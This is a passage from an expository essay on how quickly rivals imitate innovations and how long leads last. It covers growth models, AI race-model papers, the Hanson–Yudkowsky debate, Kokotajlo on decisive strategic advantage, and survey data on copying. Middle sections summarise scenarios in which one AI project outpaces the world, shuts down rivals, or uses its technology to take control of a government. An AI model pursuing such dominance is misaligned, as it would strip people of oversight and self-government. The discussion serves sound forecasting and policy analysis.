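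These effects are easy to calculate in a simplified version where no lead can exceed one step. Suppose that a leader earns 1 unit of profit per decade, a laggard earns nothing, and two level firms earn 0.2 each. A firm's research costs half the square of the average number of discoveries it makes per decade, and firms maximise their long-run average profit. Without imitation, two level firms make 1.26 discoveries each per decade, and a laggard makes 0.63. If competition were softer, so that level firms earned 0.5 each, they would gain less by pulling ahead and would make only 1.00 each. A laggard would gain more by drawing level and would make 0.73.

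Now suppose that laggards can also catch up for free by copying, which happens at random but at a known average rate.

| Copies per decade | Discoveries per decade, each level firm | Discoveries per decade, laggard | Average life of a lead | Advances of the frontier per decade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.26 | 0.63 | 16 years | 0.51 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.22 | 8 years | 0.61 |
| 2 | 0.37 | 0.11 | 5 years | 0.54 |
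| 4 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 2 years 6 months | 0.36 |

As copying becomes easier, firms do less research in either position, because a lead doesn't last long enough to repay much of its cost. But copying also keeps more industries level, and level firms do the most research. The share of level industries rises from 20% without copying to 50% at one copy per decade, enough to make the frontier advance faster overall. Beyond that rate, the loss of incentive outweighs the gain from having more level industries. Aghion and his co-authors found something similar in their full model, where a little imitation almost always raises growth and too much lowers it.

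In the gap equation, a higher diffusion rate shortens the lag but doesn't change the leader's speed. In the step-by-step model, a higher rate can also slow the leader down, so a policy that makes copying harder lengthens leads and may either speed up or slow down progress at the frontier. Some economists have reported that knowledge has spread more slowly between firms in recent decades, and this too could have either effect on the frontier.

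### Race models of AI in 2026

Two 2026 papers by Fudenberg and Koh, *Racing to Ruin* and *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, apply this kind of reasoning to AI companies, and both suggest that it may also apply to the United States and China. In both papers, advancing the frontier can cause a disaster that ends both firms' profits. Self-interested firms may hold back if this danger is great enough, but not if it is small.

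Because the danger is shared, a leader has a reason to give up its lead that it doesn't have in the patent models. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, each firm can move at any speed up to a common maximum, while safety research advances at a fixed, slower pace. In one illustration, the leader slows to the pace of safety research, which is half the maximum, and the follower continues at full speed until it catches up. Both then move at the slower pace. The leader slows down only if it expects the follower to do so too. If the follower would keep racing regardless, the leader would earn about 1.5% less by slowing down for a while than by racing from the start, so it would keep its lead.

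AI companies often use a new model internally before releasing it. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a fixed lag between reaching a capability and releasing it, during which rivals cannot see it. Suppose two firms have been moving at half speed, and the lag is six months. One of them secretly changes to full speed. Every month it gains half a month's worth of full-speed progress on its rival, so after six months it is three months ahead. Only then does the rival see an unexpectedly good product. The rival can move to full speed as well, but no faster, so the lead remains three months. In general, if g is the agreed speed as a fraction of the maximum and L is the release lag, the lead is

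lead = (1 − g) × L

Doubling the lag to a year would double the lead to six months. A larger potential lead makes breaking an agreement more tempting, so a longer lag makes mutual restraint harder to sustain. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms could benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for example by letting outside evaluators follow it.

In the 1983 patent-race model, delayed information helps a follower catch up without the leader noticing. The firms in the present model start level, and the delay helps whichever one breaks the agreement. In both models, the delay helps the firm that is moving faster than its rival expects.

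The lead is permanent in this model because neither firm learns from the other and both have the same top speed. If the follower learned from the leader, as in the gap equation, that would erode the lead, though perhaps not until the release, since rivals cannot study a product they have never seen. The lead could also be larger than the formula gives if the firm used its hidden model to speed up its own research, which the formula leaves out.

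Delayed information creates leads in *Racing to Ruin* as well, but there the lead goes to the firm that stops second. Both firms advance at the same speed until they stop for good, and each learns that the other has stopped only after a random delay. Each prefers to stop second, because a firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. If detection takes three months on average, a firm that waits to detect its rival's stop before stopping itself ends up three months ahead on average. The delay also discourages either firm from stopping first.

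Unlike the previous two papers, *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) considers how AI changes research. It models research firms that can hand some of their tasks to AI. Because AI helps every challenger, innovations arrive faster and each innovator's monopoly ends sooner. Some automation encourages firms to attempt more radical inventions, but under certain conditions further automation shortens monopolies so much that firms turn to smaller, safer improvements.

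## The debate over local and global growth in an intelligence explosion

In the growth models, a leader pulls away if its progress compounds faster than its knowledge spreads to rivals. Advanced AI might be such a case. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good observed that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that surpassed every human at such work could design even better machines. He called the result an intelligence explosion. The growth might be local, with one project leaving everyone else behind, or global, with a connected world economy speeding up together.

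The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about this in a series of blog posts in late 2008, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). They had no self-improving AI to study, so they argued from economic theory and from analogies with evolution, farming, industry and business.

### Many small innovations, mostly from elsewhere

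Hanson began with an imaginary firm, UberTool, whose tools help improve one another. It keeps the improvements to itself and plans to emerge only when its costs are low enough for it to dominate most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

In his view, the computer scientist Douglas Engelbart had come closest to trying it. In 1962 Engelbart proposed building computer tools that would help people build better computer tools. His team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext, email and videoconferencing in 1968. But the tools didn't make the team radically more productive, even at improving the tools. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed.

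Hanson doubted that Engelbart would have done much better if he had travelled forward in time and seen modern software. He argued that most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users. Engelbart's team is only one case, and it showed its work to a thousand professionals. Its failure is therefore evidence about the value of a head start, but little evidence about what a more secretive team could do.

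How much a project gains from speeding up its own research depends on how many of its insights come from outside. Suppose a project makes 1% of the discoveries it uses and gets the rest from others. If AI doubles the project's own output, its overall progress speeds up by only 1%. The project would have to become 99 times as productive to make half of the discoveries it uses.

Hanson also argued from past accelerations, counting three big jumps in the growth rate that came with the first humans, farming and industry. Humans left chimpanzees far behind, but the gains from farming and industry spread much more widely. He attributed the wider spread mainly to information leaking more easily, partly because people had come to share more standards. He expected the next jump to be worldwide too, unless the barriers to sharing information turned out to be more like the one between humans and chimpanzees.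 Three cases are very few to generalise from, especially as one was extremely local.

Robin Hanson listed conditions that affect how far the winner of a technological competition finishes ahead of the others. The margin grows if success depends on a few crucial design choices, if earlier wins help a competitor win again, or if the law stops competitors from sharing. It shrinks if information leaks or if competitors need inputs from one another. Yudkowsky agreed with the list but added "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own improvement. He thought recursivity and cumulative advantage explained why human brains had taken over and the computing pioneer Douglas Engelbart had not.

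### Gains that stay inside one system

Human discoveries make further discoveries easier, but they have barely changed the brains that make them. Yudkowsky argued that an AI able to redesign itself would remove this limit. He compared the change to reinvesting a bond's payments instead of just collecting them. In the growth models, this kind of feedback raises the effective exponent.

Hanson replied that ordinary economies are full of such loops. Better transport, for example, widens markets, which allows more specialisation, including specialisation in making better transport. Yudkowsky thought that much of the diminishing returns in human economies came from bad incentives, unwieldy organisations and regulation, which would not affect a single mind. But any researcher, human or not, tends to pick the easiest improvements first, which Hanson considered a basic cause of diminishing returns.

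Even very fast self-improvement would not produce a local explosion if rivals could copy each improvement. Yudkowsky argued that they couldn't, because in 2008 every AI project used a different design and hardly any program could import what another had learned. Even if two AIs ran the same code, he wrote, their thoughts about an apple would effectively be in different languages if each had formed its own ideas on first seeing one. Changes to an AI's source code would be just as hard to trade between different designs. AIs that could understand and adapt one another's algorithms could do AI research themselves, and he expected the explosion to have started by then.

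Hanson thought the variety was a sign of an immature field. New technologies first appear in many incompatible forms, and then engineers learn what works and users settle on a standard. Steam-powered cars and pneumatic mail lost out this way. Groups that share a standard can build on one another's improvements, so they usually beat loners who start from scratch.

Yudkowsky and Hanson also disagreed about how long a project could stay hidden. Yudkowsky expected an intelligence explosion to take weeks or hours. Hanson pointed out that if it took two years and became visible after the first year, the rest of the world might have a year to destroy the AI. Yudkowsky answered that keeping a secret for two years is difficult but hardly unheard of.

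### Why the leading nation is not vastly ahead

Five years later, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) raised a difficult question for his own side. If knowledge brings increasing returns, the country that knows most should keep pulling ahead, so why isn't the leading nation vastly richer than the runner-up?

He answered that knowledge crosses borders. China's economy was growing at about 8% a year, compared with about 3% for Australia's, because China could cheaply import knowledge that others had already produced. Early humans and their ancestors, by contrast, moved steadily further ahead of chimpanzees because their genetic improvements never entered the chimpanzee gene pool. He argued that chimpanzees would have kept up if genes had passed freely between the species.

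This explains China better than the poorest countries, many of which fell further behind in Benhabib and Spiegel's data even though the same knowledge was available to them. Diminishing returns could also explain why the leading nation isn't vastly ahead, because a φ below 1 limits the ratio between leader and follower even if no knowledge leaks. Yudkowsky rejected diminishing returns as the explanation for China's faster growth, but comparing two countries can't rule them out.

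For one AI project to pull away as humans did, its situation would have to differ from a nation's in several ways. Most of its progress would have to come from its own AI's work, despite all the research elsewhere. Rivals would have to be unable to copy, buy or quickly rediscover the results. And each improvement would have to make the next one easier to find, or make possible enough extra research to offset the growing difficulty.

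A project that grew fast enough could also stay ahead with weaker barriers. Yudkowsky illustrated this with an example he considered too extreme to believe. If one simple trick led to superintelligence within five seconds, the runner-up would almost certainly not find it in time, however similar the two projects were. In his less extreme local scenario, a burst of progress near the end turns a seven-day lead into a gap large enough for the leading project to shut down its rivals. This corresponds to the growth models in which the pace of growth overtakes the diffusion rate.

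In his global scenario, AIs are similar enough to trade improvements easily. An AI gains more by selling a discovery to many others than by keeping it. When one project has solved 90% of a problem, another has solved 88%. Even in this scenario, humans might not share in the growth, because an improvement to an AI's algorithms can't be installed in a human brain.

Yudkowsky still leaned towards the local scenario, mainly because he expected very large returns to self-improvement. But open-source chess programs had progressed faster by sharing algorithms, and this, together with Hanson's argument about standards, moved him significantly towards thinking the global scenario possible. He added that the outcome might be close enough to depend on policy, such as whether one project received much more money and computing power than the next.

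### Small leads and nearly equal followers

The philosopher Nick Bostrom took up the same question in *Superintelligence* (2014). He defined a decisive strategic advantage as a lead large enough to permit complete world domination, and asked how a typical lead compares with the time an AI would take to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. A project a few months behind would be too late if the transition took days, but several projects could advance together if it took decades.

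Bostrom listed past races for nuclear weapons, missiles and space flight, in which the second country usually succeeded within a few years of the first. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb four years after the United States, and the United States launched a satellite about four months after the Soviet Union. The governments in these races badly wanted to catch up, so lags may be longer for technologies that matter less to rivals.

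Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, expected a more gradual change. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), he argued that before anyone builds an extremely capable AI, somebody will probably have built a slightly worse one. The same project could have built both, so gradual progress doesn't by itself mean that rivals will have systems nearly as good as the leader's. Knowledge also has to spread to them, or they have to make similar progress on their own.

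*Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) summarises and then disputes a broader argument that people often made when citing Christiano. They argued that sudden jumps in technology are rare and that no single project is likely to innovate more than the rest of the world combined. They also argued that innovations spread through trade and theft, and that weaker parties can form a coalition against the strongest. Christiano's slogan was that the future would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. Kokotajlo called this scenario a soft takeoff.

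### The argument from a short lead

Kokotajlo accepted the slogan for the sake of argument, but still put the chance that a single AI project could gain a decisive strategic advantage at 30% or more.

He first argued that a 30-year lead would have been enough at several points in the last 300 years. Iron-hulled steamships had made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and he thought that Germany as it was in 1939 could probably have defeated the whole world of 1910. If progress runs 10 to 100 times faster, he reasoned, the required lead shrinks from 30 years to between 0.3 and 3 years. Leads of that length are fairly common among technology projects.

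His historical comparisons involve armies and fleets that already existed. A project with better designs would still have to turn them into weapons or some other form of power before its rivals caught up. The lead it needs therefore shrinks in proportion to the speedup in research only if production speeds up just as much.

Kokotajlo described a simple model to answer the objection that no project can outpace the whole world. Each project makes discoveries and either publishes or hoards them. It can use its own hoard and everything public. The project with the largest hoard has access to the most ideas, even though the others together discover far more. It also makes slightly faster progress than the runner-up, so its hoard grows faster.

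Hoarded ideas might escape through leaks, spies or sales. Kokotajlo expected leaks and spying to increase only a little, because people, companies and governments would still work much as they do now. He noted that the Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build a bomb. A leader also wouldn't necessarily have to sell its discoveries early, since investors or a parent company can support an AI company through years of losses. Britain tried and failed to keep its early industrial technology at home, but he thought a whole economy was much leakier than an AI project.

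He took the possibility of a coalition less seriously. He argued that AI research depends on a few talented people talking face to face, which makes it harder to pool than trade is. Even a successful coalition would be one more project that might gain the advantage.

In Kokotajlo's scenario, the leading companies stop publishing. The front-runner is a year ahead, but leaks, spying and sales cut its lead to six months by the middle of the takeoff. He equated those six months with 15 to 150 years of the Industrial Revolution. At 10 to 100 times the speed of the Industrial Revolution, six months would equal only 5 to 50 years, so his figure requires a speed-up of 30 to 300 times.

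### Hoarded ideas and clock time

In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo corrected a mistake of his that, as far as he could tell, none of his critics had noticed. He had confused a lead measured in hoarded ideas with one measured in clock time, which any general speed-up shortens. If two identical cars accelerate up the same ramp, one three seconds behind the other, the distance between them grows but the front car stays three seconds ahead. Likewise, if every project hoards all its ideas, the leader gets further ahead in ideas but not in time.

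The leader's position is worse if it depends on public research. Kokotajlo considered a leader that makes 10% of its new discoveries itself and gets the other 90% from public sources, which help its rivals equally. Its lead in ideas grows slightly, but its lead in time shrinks dramatically.

Suppose, for example, that public research produces 90 ideas a year, the leader finds 10 more and keeps them secret, and a follower has only the public ones. Once the leader has 270 secret ideas, the follower needs 3 years to match the leader's present total. If all research then runs ten times as fast, public research produces 900 ideas a year and the leader finds 100 secret ones. The follower can now make up the same 270 ideas in less than 4 months. After three more years the leader has 570 secret ideas, but its lead is still under 8 months. It would need 2,700 to be 3 years ahead again, which would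 take about 24 years from the speed-up.

Kokotajlo concluded that keeping a 3-year lead throughout a soft takeoff would be almost as hard as turning a 3-year lead into a 30-year one in the twentieth century. When one reader asked whether a decisive strategic advantage depends on the lead in ideas rather than the lead in time, Kokotajlo conceded that it might. In the example, a 30-year lead at the old pace and a 3-year lead at ten times the pace both require 2,700 hoarded ideas. If the required lead in time shrinks in proportion to the speed-up, the number of ideas required stays the same, and the leader can collect them in fewer years.

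### If leaks keep their old pace

Fewer years would mean fewer leaks if spies and departing employees work no faster than before. Another reader made this point, and Kokotajlo replied that it would certainly be a factor but might not be enough to offset the automatic shortening of the lead. How much it helps depends on the size of the speed-up. The table continues the example, with the leader starting with 270 hoarded ideas and losing a share of them to leaks. At the old pace, the leak rate is 10% a year.

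| Pace of research | Pace of leaks | Hoard after 3 years | Lead in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Unchanged | 226 ideas | 2.5 years |
| 10 times faster | Unchanged | 459 ideas | 6 months |
| 10 times faster | 10 times faster | 108 ideas | 6 weeks |
| 100 times faster | Unchanged | 2,792 ideas | 4 months |
| 100 times faster | 100 times faster | 100 ideas | 4 days |

Only one of these leaders accumulates more than 2,700 secret ideas, and to do so its research must run a hundred times faster while its ideas leak no faster than before. If research runs ten times faster and the leak rate stays the same, the leader can never hold more than 1,000 secret ideas, because at that point they leak as fast as it finds new ones. The example leaves out any help that secret ideas give the leader's own research, which would make their number grow faster.

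A leader that does more of the world's research would also need less time. Kokotajlo suggested that a company with 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably reach a decisive strategic advantage. With that share and no leaks, the leader in the example would pass 2,700 ideas after about six years if research ran at ten times the old pace. At a hundred times the old pace, it would take about eight months.

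Although Kokotajlo withdrew his original argument, he still thought a decisive strategic advantage was probably more likely in a soft takeoff than in the past. He also found that he and Christiano disagreed less than he had thought. *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* quotes Christiano as agreeing that a major world power could pull ahead technologically and eventually win a war easily, and that this would take less time as progress accelerated. Christiano doubted only that a smaller entity such as a company could do it. Kokotajlo replied that a company wouldn't need to fight a government if it could use its technology to enhance its lobbying and activism and gain control of one that way.

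### Predictions that later AI has borne on

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, an essay written when GPT-4 was a leading model, scored the predictions that Hanson and Yudkowsky had made in the course of their debate and judged Hanson's slightly better overall. This evidence bears only indirectly on their main dispute, which is about what happens when an AI improves itself, because it comes from years when humans did the research.

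Yudkowsky predicted more accurately what kind of AI would succeed. Hanson had admired Cyc, a huge database of hand-entered facts, and he thought computer copies of human brains were slightly more likely to arrive first than hand-programmed AI. Modern language models overtook both approaches. But we can infer little from either man's predictions about whether a leader can keep its lead.

The predictions about sharing matter more. As Hanson expected, AI designs converged, and most leading systems came to use a neural network design called the transformer. A better transformer can help with speech, images and text, so one project's improvement is useful to many others. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* counts this as a clear win for Hanson.

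Several commenters disagreed, because developers still trained most new language models from scratch instead of reusing what an older one had learned. Others answered that developers can sometimes combine two models by averaging their trained parameters, though usually only if the models started from the same parameters and shared their early training. Hobbyists were also training smaller models on text that GPT-4 had produced, a form of distillation. Methods have moved between projects more easily than Yudkowsky expected, but the contents of a trained model have been harder to transfer directly. One commenter added that the source code Yudkowsky had in mind may correspond to the trained parameters rather than the transformer design. If so, the spread of the transformer is weaker evidence against him.

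The two men also disagreed about how much an AI would need from human civilisation. Hanson thought it would have to inherit a vast stock of knowledge, whereas Yudkowsky thought the right design could do without most of it. In 2017 the program AlphaGo Zero became superhuman at the board game Go without studying any human games, and Yudkowsky claimed this as support for his view. Hanson considered it very weak evidence, since he had always allowed for quick progress on narrow tasks. GPT-4 and similar models, which are much more general, learned from a large share of everything people have written. To the extent that their ability comes from public text, rivals can train on the same text.

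Yudkowsky had guessed that about ten insights would be needed, or perhaps only one or two, while Hanson expected many small ones. The number matters because a rival needs much less time to rediscover two ideas than hundreds. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, attributed GPT-4's advantage over its predecessor to many small improvements, which sounds like Hanson's view. But one commenter thought the main difference was more computing power, and predicted that within a few years simple code containing at most two new ideas would match GPT-4.

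Yudkowsky's clearest error was about computing power. He thought a mind about as clever as a human's could probably run on a desktop computer from 2008, and he expected better algorithms to matter far more than better hardware. By one estimate in the comments, the computing power used to train the largest models grew more than 10,000-fold between 2012 and 2020, while algorithms for one standard image-recognition task became 44 times more efficient. Commenters disputed how much hardware had limited progress, since researchers also needed time to work out how to use it. But a project that has to buy more chips at every step will find it harder to improve overnight or unnoticed.

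Dependence on chips counts against Yudkowsky's picture of a small project that suddenly overtakes the world, but it doesn't settle the question in Hanson's favour, because it may help a large project that is already ahead. Many projects can use the same algorithm at once but not the same chip, so a leader that owns most of the chips keeps that advantage even after its followers have learned everything it knows.

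## How long firms take to imitate one another

The step-by-step model treats the rate of copying as known. In a 1981 study, Edwin Mansfield, Mark Schwartz and Samuel Wagner tried to measure how much it costs a firm to copy a rival's product and how long it takes. They collected figures on 48 new products from major chemical, drug, electronics and machinery firms in the north-eastern United States, choosing both the firms and the products more or less at random. They counted an imitator's spending on research, its factory, initial marketing and any work to get around a patent. They measured its time from the start of its research to the day the copy went on sale. Mansfield put the average cost at about 65% of the innovator's and the average time at about 70% in *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*.

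Nishimura (2018), in *コピーの実態*, a Japanese review of research on copying, reports that nine of the 48 imitations cost less than 40% of what the innovator had spent, while seven cost as much or more. Mansfield attributes many of the expensive ones to know-how that the innovator had gained from making related products and that its patents did not reveal.

For 34 of the products, an imitation already existed. For the other 14, the innovator estimated what an imitation would require and may have misjudged its rivals. The 34 actual cases leave out firms that tried and gave up, as one of Collins's laser groups did, so the averages probably make copying look easier than it was.

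### When rivals find out

How far a rival lags behind the innovator depends on both how long it takes to imitate the product and when it starts, which can be before or after the product goes on sale. Suppose an innovator takes 4 years to develop a product and a rival takes 70% as long, or 2.8 years. If the rival starts on the day of the launch, it arrives 2.8 years later. If it needs another year to find out how the product works, it arrives 3.8 years after the launch. If it started a year before the launch, it arrives 1.8 years after it.

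Mansfield's *How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?* (1985) used data from 100 American firms to study how soon rivals learn of new technology, the starting point for imitation. Rivals generally knew of a decision to develop a new product or process within 12 to 18 months. They generally learned in detail what it was and how it worked within about a year. According to Nishimura, a fifth of the decisions leaked in less than six months, and rivals heard about products sooner than processes. They learned some of the details from suppliers, customers and patent applications, and others by taking the product apart.

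In the example, a rival would hear of the four-year project before it was half finished. At that point, the rival would learn only that a competitor thought the product worth attempting. It would get proof that the product works later, and the details after that.

Research that builds on another firm's work takes longer to appear. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* measured the delay by counting citations and used the most common lag to indicate speed. Scientific findings took 3.3 years to pass from one firm to another, and the same companies' technology took 4.8 years. These lags are longer than Mansfield's partly because a firm has to do some research of its own before it can cite a rival.

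### How long a copy takes

The broadest evidence on copying times comes from a Yale University survey in the early 1980s. Levin, Klevorick and colleagues (1987), in *Appropriating the Returns from Industrial Research and Development*, asked 650 research managers in 130 American manufacturing industries how long a capable firm would need to duplicate a competitor's innovation well enough to significantly affect the market. The table counts industries by their median respondent's answer.

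| New product | Up to 1 year | 1 to 3 years | More than 3 years | Timely copy impossible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical, unpatented | 85 | 39 | 5 | 0 |
| Typical, patented | 44 | 72 | 10 | 3 |
| Major, unpatented | 25 | 89 | 13 | 2 |
| Major, patented | 8 | 64 | 48 | 9 |

Costs followed the same pattern. In just over half of the industries, a rival could duplicate a typical unpatented product for at most 50% of the innovator's research cost. In more than four fifths of the industries, duplicating a major patented product was estimated to cost more than 75% of the innovator's research cost, or a timely copy was considered impossible.

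These are managers' opinions about what is typical in their industry, and managers in the same industry often disagreed. The sample also left out firms without publicly traded shares, including most start-ups. Still, the answers fit reasonably well with Mansfield's figures, which were based on particular products.

In most of the industries, managers thought that only three to five firms were capable of duplicating a major new product, and in about a fifth they thought that two or fewer were. The times in the table therefore describe close followers. They give little evidence of how long a distant follower would need, and it is for distant followers that Nelson and Phelps's rule and the logistic rule differ most.

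For products, managers rated a firm's own research as the best way to learn about a rival's technology, at 5.0 on a scale from 1 to 7. Reverse engineering came next at 4.8 and licensing at 4.6. Hiring the innovator's researchers scored 4.1, about the same as publications and technical meetings. One manager told Levin and colleagues that working out what a competitor had done could also help a firm's other research. This supports Cohen and Levinthal's view that a follower needs its own research to copy, and makes it hard to tell how much of a follower's progress is copying.

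How soon a rival copies a product depends on its willingness as well as its ability. Nishimura describes a study by Lee, Smith and Grimm (2003) of 82 new products in brewing, long-distance telephony and personal computers, which competitors copied 632 times. Competitors copied the more radical products more often and sooner, perhaps because they feared falling too far behind. The researchers had expected firms to hesitate over radical products because their profits were hard to judge. In the Yale survey, however, major innovations took longer to duplicate than typical ones. These findings can both be true if rivals start work on a major innovation earlier or put more effort into it.

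### How innovators profit despite copying

Patents delay copying less than their legal life suggests. Rivals imitated 60% of the commercially successful patented products in the 1981 study within four years of their introduction. Mansfield's *R&D and Innovation* (1984) reports how much patents added to the cost of imitating 33 of the products. Patents raised the cost by less than 20% for 23 of them and at least doubled it for six.

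Drugs are the main exception. A patent raised the cost of imitating a drug by about 30% at the median, compared with 7% in electronics and machinery. Levin and colleagues think patents work well for chemicals because it is easy to show that two molecules are identical and hard to show that parts of two complicated machines do the same job in the same way. But managers thought some complicated products, such as guided missiles and some industrial machinery, were very expensive to duplicate with or without a patent.

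In most industries, managers relied on advantages other than patents. For new products, they rated sales and service 5.6 out of 7, lead time 5.4 and moving quickly down the learning curve 5.1. Patents scored 4.3 and secrecy 3.6. For new production processes, which a firm can keep hidden inside its factories, secrecy scored 4.3 and patents 3.5. Scherer (2015) cites a British study in which 25 companies estimated that they would cut research spending by only 8% on average if they had to license all their patents at reasonable royalties.

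The Yale data show almost no connection between how long copying takes and how much managers value lead time. Being first can evidently be profitable even if a copy appears soon, since the innovator may have won customers and lowered its costs by then.

A later survey, run from Carnegie Mellon University, found firms relying much more on secrecy. *Protecting Their Intellectual Assets* (Cohen, Nelson and Walsh, 2000) covers 1,478 replies from the 3,240 American industrial laboratories surveyed in 1994. The laboratories reported that secrecy and lead time had each effectively protected their firms' advantage for slightly more than half of new products. Patents ranked last among the major methods.

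Cohen and colleagues compared larger firms in 33 industries that both surveys covered. For products, secrecy ranked among the top two methods in none of these industries in the Yale survey, but in 24 by 1994. For processes, the number rose from 12 to 31. The surveys used different scales and somewhat different lists of methods, which might explain part of the change. But in a separate American survey of 236 firms in 1995, which used a scale like Yale's, secrecy also ranked just behind lead time. And when Japanese firms answered the same questions as the Carnegie Mellon sample, they rated secrecy the least effective of the major methods, so the wording alone does not produce a high ranking for secrecy.

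The change is probably real, then, at least for large American manufacturers. It is harder to say how much the change slowed imitation, because neither survey measured how long particular secrets lasted, and Mansfield's figures on leaks predate it.

### Matching the leader's cost and quality

A firm that has copied a rival's product may still be unable to make it as cheaply or as well. Segerstrom cites John Tilton's 1971 finding that Japanese firms began commercial production of American semiconductor inventions after an average of one year. That figure measures how long the first Japanese chips took to reach the market, not how cheaply their makers could produce them.

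In *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry* (1994), Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow studied costs using quarterly data on individual firms for seven generations of memory chips between 1974 and 1992. Costs fell by about 20% with each doubling of experience. A firm learned three times as much from making one more chip itself as from another firm making one.

A firm learns less from a chip made by a rival than from one of its own, but its rivals together usually make many more chips than it does. Suppose a leader has made 30% of the world's chips of one generation and a follower 10%. If each chip made elsewhere counts for a third of a chip made at home, the leader has as much experience as if it had made 53% of the world's chips itself, and the follower as if it had made 40%. At Irwin and Klenow's learning rate, the leader's costs are about 9% lower than the follower's. Without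 spillovers, the leader would have three times the follower's experience and 30% lower costs.

They also found that knowledge spread between countries as easily as within them, and that experience with one generation of chips usually did not help with the next. Firms therefore have to win this kind of cost lead again every few years. The finding may not apply to industries where products change more slowly.

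Firms try harder to keep process knowledge at home than product knowledge. Mansfield's *R&D and Innovation* reports how seven major American chemical firms expected, in 1974, to exploit their research abroad in the first five years. They expected to use foreign subsidiaries in 72% of projects for entirely new products and 17% of projects for entirely new processes. In the other 83% of process projects, they meant to keep the process in the United States and export what it made. They thought it was much harder to detect illegal copying of a process by a foreign firm than illegal copying of a product.

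Udo Zander and Bruce Kogut (1995) used 35 important Swedish innovations to test whether know-how spreads faster when it is easy to write down or teach. According to Nishimura's summary, such know-how moved faster between parts of the same company, but competitors did not copy it significantly faster. With only 35 cases, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. All 35 were also commercial successes, so rivals had good reason to copy them however difficult that was.

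Some followers end up with a better product than the pioneer's. In *Pioneer Advantage* (1993), Peter Golder and Gerard Tellis traced about 500 brands in 50 product categories through publications from the time. Almost half of the pioneers had failed, and the average market share of pioneers was about 10%. The firms that led their markets in the early growth years had entered an average of 13 years after the pioneer and did much better in the long run.

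Earlier studies had found that pioneers held a much larger market share. Many of those studies surveyed only surviving firms, and a successful survivor may wrongly remember itself as the first. Golder and Tellis's historical method avoids both mistakes. But a pioneer can fail because it ran out of money or launched before customers were ready, so the pioneers' failure rate is better evidence of how little a head start guarantees than of how fast rivals copy.

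### Faster entry and wider gaps

Over most of the twentieth century, competitors seem to have arrived sooner and sooner. Rajshree Agarwal and Michael Gort's *First-Mover Advantage and the Speed of Competitive Entry* (2001) measured the time between the commercial introduction of each of 46 major product innovations and the start of entry by competitors. It fell from almost 33 years around 1900 to 3.4 years for products introduced between 1967 and 1986. The later figure is close to the copying times the Yale managers gave for major products.

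Part of the fall may come from how the products were chosen. A product counts as a major innovation only if it eventually found a large market, and a recent product that has yet to attract a competitor is less likely to be on the list. Early pioneers also sometimes waited decades for demand to appear, so their rivals may have been able to enter but had no reason to. These problems are very unlikely to explain the whole tenfold drop.

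In later productivity data, however, the gap between leading firms and the rest widened. Dan Andrews, Chiara Criscuolo and Peter Gal (2016), in *The Best versus the Rest*, compared firms in more than 20 member countries of the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies. Between 2001 and 2013, output per worker in manufacturing grew by 2.8% a year among the most productive 5% of firms in each industry and by 0.6% among the others. In services the rates were 3.6% and 0.4%.

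Over 12 years, growth at those rates raises the ratio of frontier firms' productivity to that of other firms by about 30% in manufacturing and 46% in services. The time lag grows too. If the manufacturing frontier had also been advancing by 2.8% a year before 2001, the average non-frontier firm would have fallen about nine years further behind by 2013. But the frontier consists of whichever firms are in the top 5% each year, so the figures do not show that the same firms kept pulling away.

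The gap may have widened because diffusion slowed, but in the gap equation it also widens if leaders speed up or followers do less research of their own. Andrews and his co-authors argue that faster leaders cannot fully explain the widening, because overall productivity did worse in the industries where the gap widened most. The gap still widened after they allowed for differences in capital and for higher prices, which can by themselves raise a firm's measured productivity.

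In *What Happened to U.S. Business Dynamism?* (2023), Ufuk Akcigit and Sina Ates link slower diffusion to the fall in new firms, more concentrated markets and higher profits seen in the United States since about 1980. They used a version of the step-by-step model to test whether lower corporate taxes, larger research subsidies, higher costs of entry or less copying by laggards could alone produce all these trends. Less copying fitted best. They also found that patents had become more concentrated among the firms that already held the most, which suggests that leaders may be using them to keep rivals away.

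They inferred the slowdown in copying from its supposed consequences, so their conclusion depends on their model and on which other explanations they considered. Hugo Hopenhayn, Julian Neira and Rish Singhania (2022), in *From Population Growth to Firm Demographics*, attribute much of the fall in new firms to slower growth of the labour force, which has nothing to do with imitation. Maarten de Ridder (2024), in *Market Power and Innovation in the Intangible Economy*, points to software. A firm that uses software well can pay a large fixed cost to make each unit more cheaply, which discourages competitors even if they understand what the leader is doing.

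Followers also stay behind under De Ridder's explanation, but it implies a different remedy. Weaker patents or more movement of staff between firms should help followers if they lack the leader's knowledge, but better access to that knowledge would do little if they lack the scale to pay for the same systems.

Faster entry and wider productivity gaps could both be real, since Agarwal and Gort measure when a competitor first offers a similar product, while Andrews and his co-authors measure how efficiently whole firms operate. Agarwal and Gort's newest products come from 1986 and the productivity data begin in 2001, so copying may have sped up for most of the twentieth century and then slowed down, perhaps as firms turned towards secrecy, a shift that Cohen and colleagues found. The direct measurements of copying are too old to settle this. Mansfield's products date from 1976 or earlier, and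 the Yale and Carnegie Mellon surveys covered manufacturers at a time when few of them sold software or online services.

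## How long countries have kept an industrial lead

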